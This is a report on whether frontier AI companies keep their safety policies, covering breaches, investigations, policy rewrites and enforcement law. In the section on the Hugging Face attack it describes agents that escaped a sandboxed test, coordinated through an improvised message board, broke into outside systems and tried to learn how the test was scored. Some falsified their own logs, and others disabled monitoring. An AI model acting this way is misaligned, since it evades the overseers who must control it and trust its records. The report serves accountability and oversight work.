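| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

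The graders used public data and information the companies supplied. Five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. A survey lets a company fill gaps in its public record, but the answers are still the company's own account. Combining six areas in one grade also obscures what matters for compliance, because a company could raise its average by sharing more information without improving its safety policy.

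The index is more reliable where graders compare successive versions of a policy, because anyone with both versions can check the finding. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* had also found commitments that seemed to have weakened without a clear justification.

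### Possible breaches that outsiders noticed

Critics in 2025 often complained that a safety report was late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March but did not publish a model card (another name for a system card) until mid-April. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. xAI missed its own deadline for completing its draft safety policy, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public saw no results until August, when xAI published a model card and the finished policy. Both companies had made their promises voluntarily, and neither faced a penalty.

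The next major case was about a safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

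OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the report it published with the model. Based on indirect tests and staff judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work on its own for long periods. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation is known.

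Outsiders could establish from published documents that OpenAI released its interpretation of the clause alongside the model that this interpretation exempted. They couldn't determine from the documents how autonomous the model was. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and this criticism holds whichever interpretation is right.

The Midas Project's next allegation, in September, concerned the risk tiers that OpenAI had not published for Astra, GPT-5.6 or the GPT-5.6 preview. Forlini reports that OpenAI was again "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer policy explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI explained why it did not think the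 tiers were central, but not why it had promised to assign them. The tiers are clearly missing from the cards, but whether this broke the law depends on whether OpenAI had promised to publish them or only to assign them.

California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. The attorney general served a subpoena on the company at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and filed suit on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the suit, which alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

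### Public and expert checking

Checking published documents requires little from the company, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check. The Midas Project needed only the policy and three system cards to find that the tiers were missing, whereas METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks and required the company's cooperation. A company also can't choose who reads its published documents or withdraw access from someone who finds a problem. Since January 2026, published claims about compliance have been somewhat stronger evidence in California, because SB 53 forbids large developers to make misleading ones.

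Readers can examine only what the company chooses to publish. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, left out the company's doubts about whether its research had already doubled in speed. Even the state of California has this problem. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general claims in the suit that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company is not transparent.

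Public scrutiny can also penalize companies for being open. The Associated Press reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. He would have had less to cite if the company had published nothing of the kind. This is the best argument for an index to mark companies down for silence, even though silence is weak evidence of a breach.

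A developer could make public checking much more useful by publishing a list of the promises in its policy with each new model. Each entry would give the page of the system card that contains the evidence or, for secret material, the name of an outsider who has seen it. If OpenAI had done this for Astra, four entries for the risk tiers would have been blank, and its staff would probably have noticed before the Midas Project did.

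## When a breach is found: investigation, disclosure and consequences

A missing test report or an employee's complaint shows only that a company may have broken its safety policy. Someone then has to find out what happened, how much it increased the risk and whether it could happen again. If the managers who may have broken the policy carry out the whole investigation themselves, outsiders must again rely on the company's word.

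### Seven steps after a suspected breach

1. **Preserve the records.** The company copies the logs, messages and model versions concerned before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
2. **Classify the breach.** Staff may have done the required work late or only in part. A departure from the policy is unauthorised if nobody with the power to approve it did so, and concealed if someone hid it from people entitled to know. One breach can be several of these at once.
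3. **Judge the added risk.** The investigator asks what could have gone wrong, given what the company knew at the time. It isn't enough that nothing did.
4. **Correct it.** Staff do the missing work, and the company restricts the model until they have finished if the risk warrants it.
5. **Tell the board**, including about any disagreement over how serious the breach was.
6. **Tell the public** what the company promised, what it did instead and for how long. It can withhold details that would help an attacker.
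7. **Check the fix.** A few months later, someone who did not design the correction tests whether it works.

The classification of the breach should determine who investigates. Internal audit can handle a late test, but a concealed breach needs an investigator who doesn't report to anyone who may have known about it, because a manager who hid a skipped test may also have influenced the records.

### Anthropic's lapses in its first year

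The four shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 make a useful exercise because they were small and the company explained how it dealt with each. The classifications below were made for this exercise, and the other entries come from Anthropic.

| Lapse | Class | Anthropic's assessment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit | Late | The extra time made the tests better | Defined the interval more clearly and extended it to six months |
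| New autonomy tests replaced placeholders without a policy update | Possibly unauthorised | The new tests were stronger | Removed the ambiguity from the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Partial | Low risk of having substantially underestimated the models | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Partial | Minimal risk while abilities improve smoothly | Acknowledged the problem in the new policy |

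None of these looks concealed. An internal report had already recorded the missing elicitation techniques, for example.

The late evaluations are the easiest to assess. If the model was improving steadily, the three-day delay added about 3 percent to the three-month interval in which it could have crossed a threshold unnoticed. The delay would have mattered far more if the company had released the model during those three days.

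The omission of some elicitation techniques is harder to assess, because it weakens the evidence the company needs to judge the risk. Anthropic may have been right that the risk was low, but to show this convincingly, it would have needed to rerun some of the tests with the missing techniques and publish the difference.

Three of the four corrections changed the policy's wording, and only the tracking of elicitation gaps changed what staff did. Each wording change had a sensible reason. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies as well as better tracking of compliance. But a board should be wary if most breaches end with a looser rule, and it should ask for a separate list of the corrections that changed the rule instead of the company's conduct.

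Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses voluntarily. But it disclosed them in the same announcement as the policy that replaced the old rules, and it judged the risk "minimal" itself.

Anthropic's update page listed no later lapses as of 26 May 2026. There may have been none, or the company may not have published another review. In August it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The gap was probably more serious than a test that ran three days late, but it is less clearly a breach, because the current policy allows noteworthy deviations from the described safeguards if Anthropic reports them. Disclosing the gap may therefore have been enough to comply.

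Other developers have mostly disclosed incidents, meaning cases where a model did something harmful or unwanted. An incident can happen even when staff follow every rule, and a breach, such as skipping a test, can occur without causing harm. METR's review of four companies in spring 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

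### How OpenAI missed the early signs

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an outside investigation. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, communicated through an internal software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. After the service failed on 4 July, the security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents had set up a new board.

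The rebuild also wiped the old message board. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone meant to destroy evidence, but the loss shows why a team has to copy the records before starting the repair. If the team had read the messages first, it might have realised that agents were working together, not just that the service was overloaded.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. In that first disclosure, OpenAI promised to discuss its findings with the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its review. A committee that can halt a release should hear about such an incident at once, since it may want to act before the review is over.

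### What METR investigated

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, and OpenAI set the period to be covered as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
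- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked METR to add the last one. The investigators originally had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

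The extra visits broadened the evidence considerably. At first the team had about 285 transcripts (each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. If it had stopped after two days, it would have relied mainly on transcripts selected because they showed signs of the intrusion.

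Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas the usual explanation in July had been that they wanted to steal its answers. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, so an investigator can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because no employee has tampered with it.

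The investigators could not rule out that they had missed larger falsifications. Much of their reading was done by unreliable AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents sometimes interpreted what they read too charitably. They could also have misled the investigators deliberately, although the investigators saw no specific case of lying.

The day before the agreement, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what METR got at OpenAI.

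| What METR considered necessary | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the main model, which it said its own researchers could not use either |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly all the relevant agents' transcripts, though most lacked a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
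| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| An assessment of whether the planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also suggested experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. These experiments would make an investigation more thorough but slower. METR accepted that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI is best understood as that kind of inquiry.

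OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that, beyond the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a company cannot expect the public to ignore that pressure. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

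The most important omission for assurance is that none of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. The public therefore learned a great deal about the agents' conduct but much less about the company's compliance. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had argued that the framework required some safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet that condition. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test, so somebody should have investigated whether the framework required them. METR's agreement, however, excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

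### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its practice faster than its written policy. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers every other use with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, new monitoring that is mandatory for the most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing power required.

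OpenAI is also revising its incident plan to specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor can check this rule easily, because the times of the alert and the pause are on record. It would also have helped in May, when a team saw a warning sign that never reached the people who later needed it.

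The written policy is less settled. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It included guidelines on investigating incidents and promised a framework to codify these practices. No finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is publicly known. Until then, a reviewer cannot easily tell which of the new practices OpenAI has promised to keep and which it could drop.

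OpenAI tested its fix by replaying the recorded incident with the new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was worth doing, but it was an easy test because OpenAI had used what it learned from the same incident to improve its monitors. A new incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, was more informative. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

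### When the company changes the rule

A company that is about to violate its safety policy can change the policy first. This leaves no breach for an auditor to find, even if the company does exactly what the old policy forbade.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in this way on 14 May 2025, by amending a footnote. The standard already did not require it to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Because of the amendment, it did not have to explain that it would miss the standard, for how long and with what risk. Perhaps no AI company could have stopped such insiders in 2025, but a company that discovers this just before a release can give that explanation instead of changing the standard.

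Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) went much further by making the promise to pause depend on competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a post. He thought the old policy had worked well where it demanded something difficult but achievable, such as strong protection against jailbreaks, but that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models in time, whatever it did. Such requirements, he argued, give staff a reason to claim that a model is below the threshold, or to read the requirement generously, instead of improving the safeguards. And if Anthropic did pause while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up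 less safe.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult, which is when the new policy allows Anthropic to continue. If every company waits for the others to pause first, none will. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm. A company that has dropped its best-known commitment will also find it harder to persuade people to rely on its next one.

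GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund saw gains in transparency, because Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but also a loss of firm commitments.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives is strong, because a rule that the company will never enforce gives false comfort and can corrupt the evaluations meant to trigger it. But the argument is at least as good a reason to replace the old promise with a demanding one that Anthropic could keep, such as a fixed delay for outside review, as it is to make the pause conditional. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and failing to use it would not be a breach that anyone could report.

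The timing also made the rewrite harder to trust. It took effect two weeks after Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.6, when the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic must have been working on such a large revision for some time, so the timing doesn't show that it was escaping a particular obligation. But because the timing can raise that suspicion, a company should have to explain what the old rule would have required.

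A sound amendment process could contain five rules:

- **Notice.** The company publishes a weaker rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Stricter rules can apply at once.
- **Comparison.** It lists every promise it has removed or weakened. Anthropic's update page links to marked-up comparisons for several minor versions but lists none for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table would be more useful.
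- **Disclosure of breaches.** It states whether it has broken the old rule or expects to within six months.
- **No benefit for current models.** The old rule continues to apply to any model that staff are already testing against it.
- **Independent approval.** A board committee without executives approves the change after hearing from someone outside the company. At Anthropic, the Trust could have this role.

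If an emergency leaves no time for notice, the company should leave the policy unchanged and grant itself a dated exception with an expiry date, so that it remains clear that the company departed from its policy.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A safety policy is not usually a contract with the public, so a citizen can't sue just because a company skipped a test. The policy can become enforceable if a statute requires the company to follow it, if the company promises to follow it in an agreement with a customer or a state, or if consumer law treats a false claim about safety as deceptive. Investors can also bring claims against a publicly traded company that misleads them about its compliance.

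California's SB 53 links the law most directly to companies' safety policies, by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets separate obligations, and companies can show they meet them by following the code of practice.

| | Who must comply | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
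| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The attorney general enforces the Act; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
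| **EU, AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A single Californian fine would be at most $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. The publicity and court case might well cost the company more than the fine.

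SB 53 has two weaknesses as a way to enforce a safety policy. First, companies must report incidents such as serious harm or a model deceiving its developer to escape control, normally within 15 days, but they do not have to report a skipped evaluation by itself. The state may never learn of one unless an employee reports it through the protected channels. Second, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce only the commitments that remain in the framework, and a cautious lawyer may advise the company to make fewer of them.

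Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could help detect breaches. An auditor who visits regularly could find a skipped test that caused no incident and that nobody reported. As with a voluntary review, how much the audits add will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor sees and what the public learns.

There has been little enforcement so far. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and the New York law is not yet in force. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

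California's suit against OpenAI is the largest test to date, but it alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices under laws that are much older than SB 53 and can apply whether or not a company has a safety policy. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents and claims that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. He also argues that the company's safety promises were deceptive. No court has ruled on the allegations.

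*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so the total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The state would need to prove 400 of them to reach the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. Its other demands could matter more. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky and a judge to order the company to change them. OpenAI could not get out of such an order by publishing a new version of its policy.
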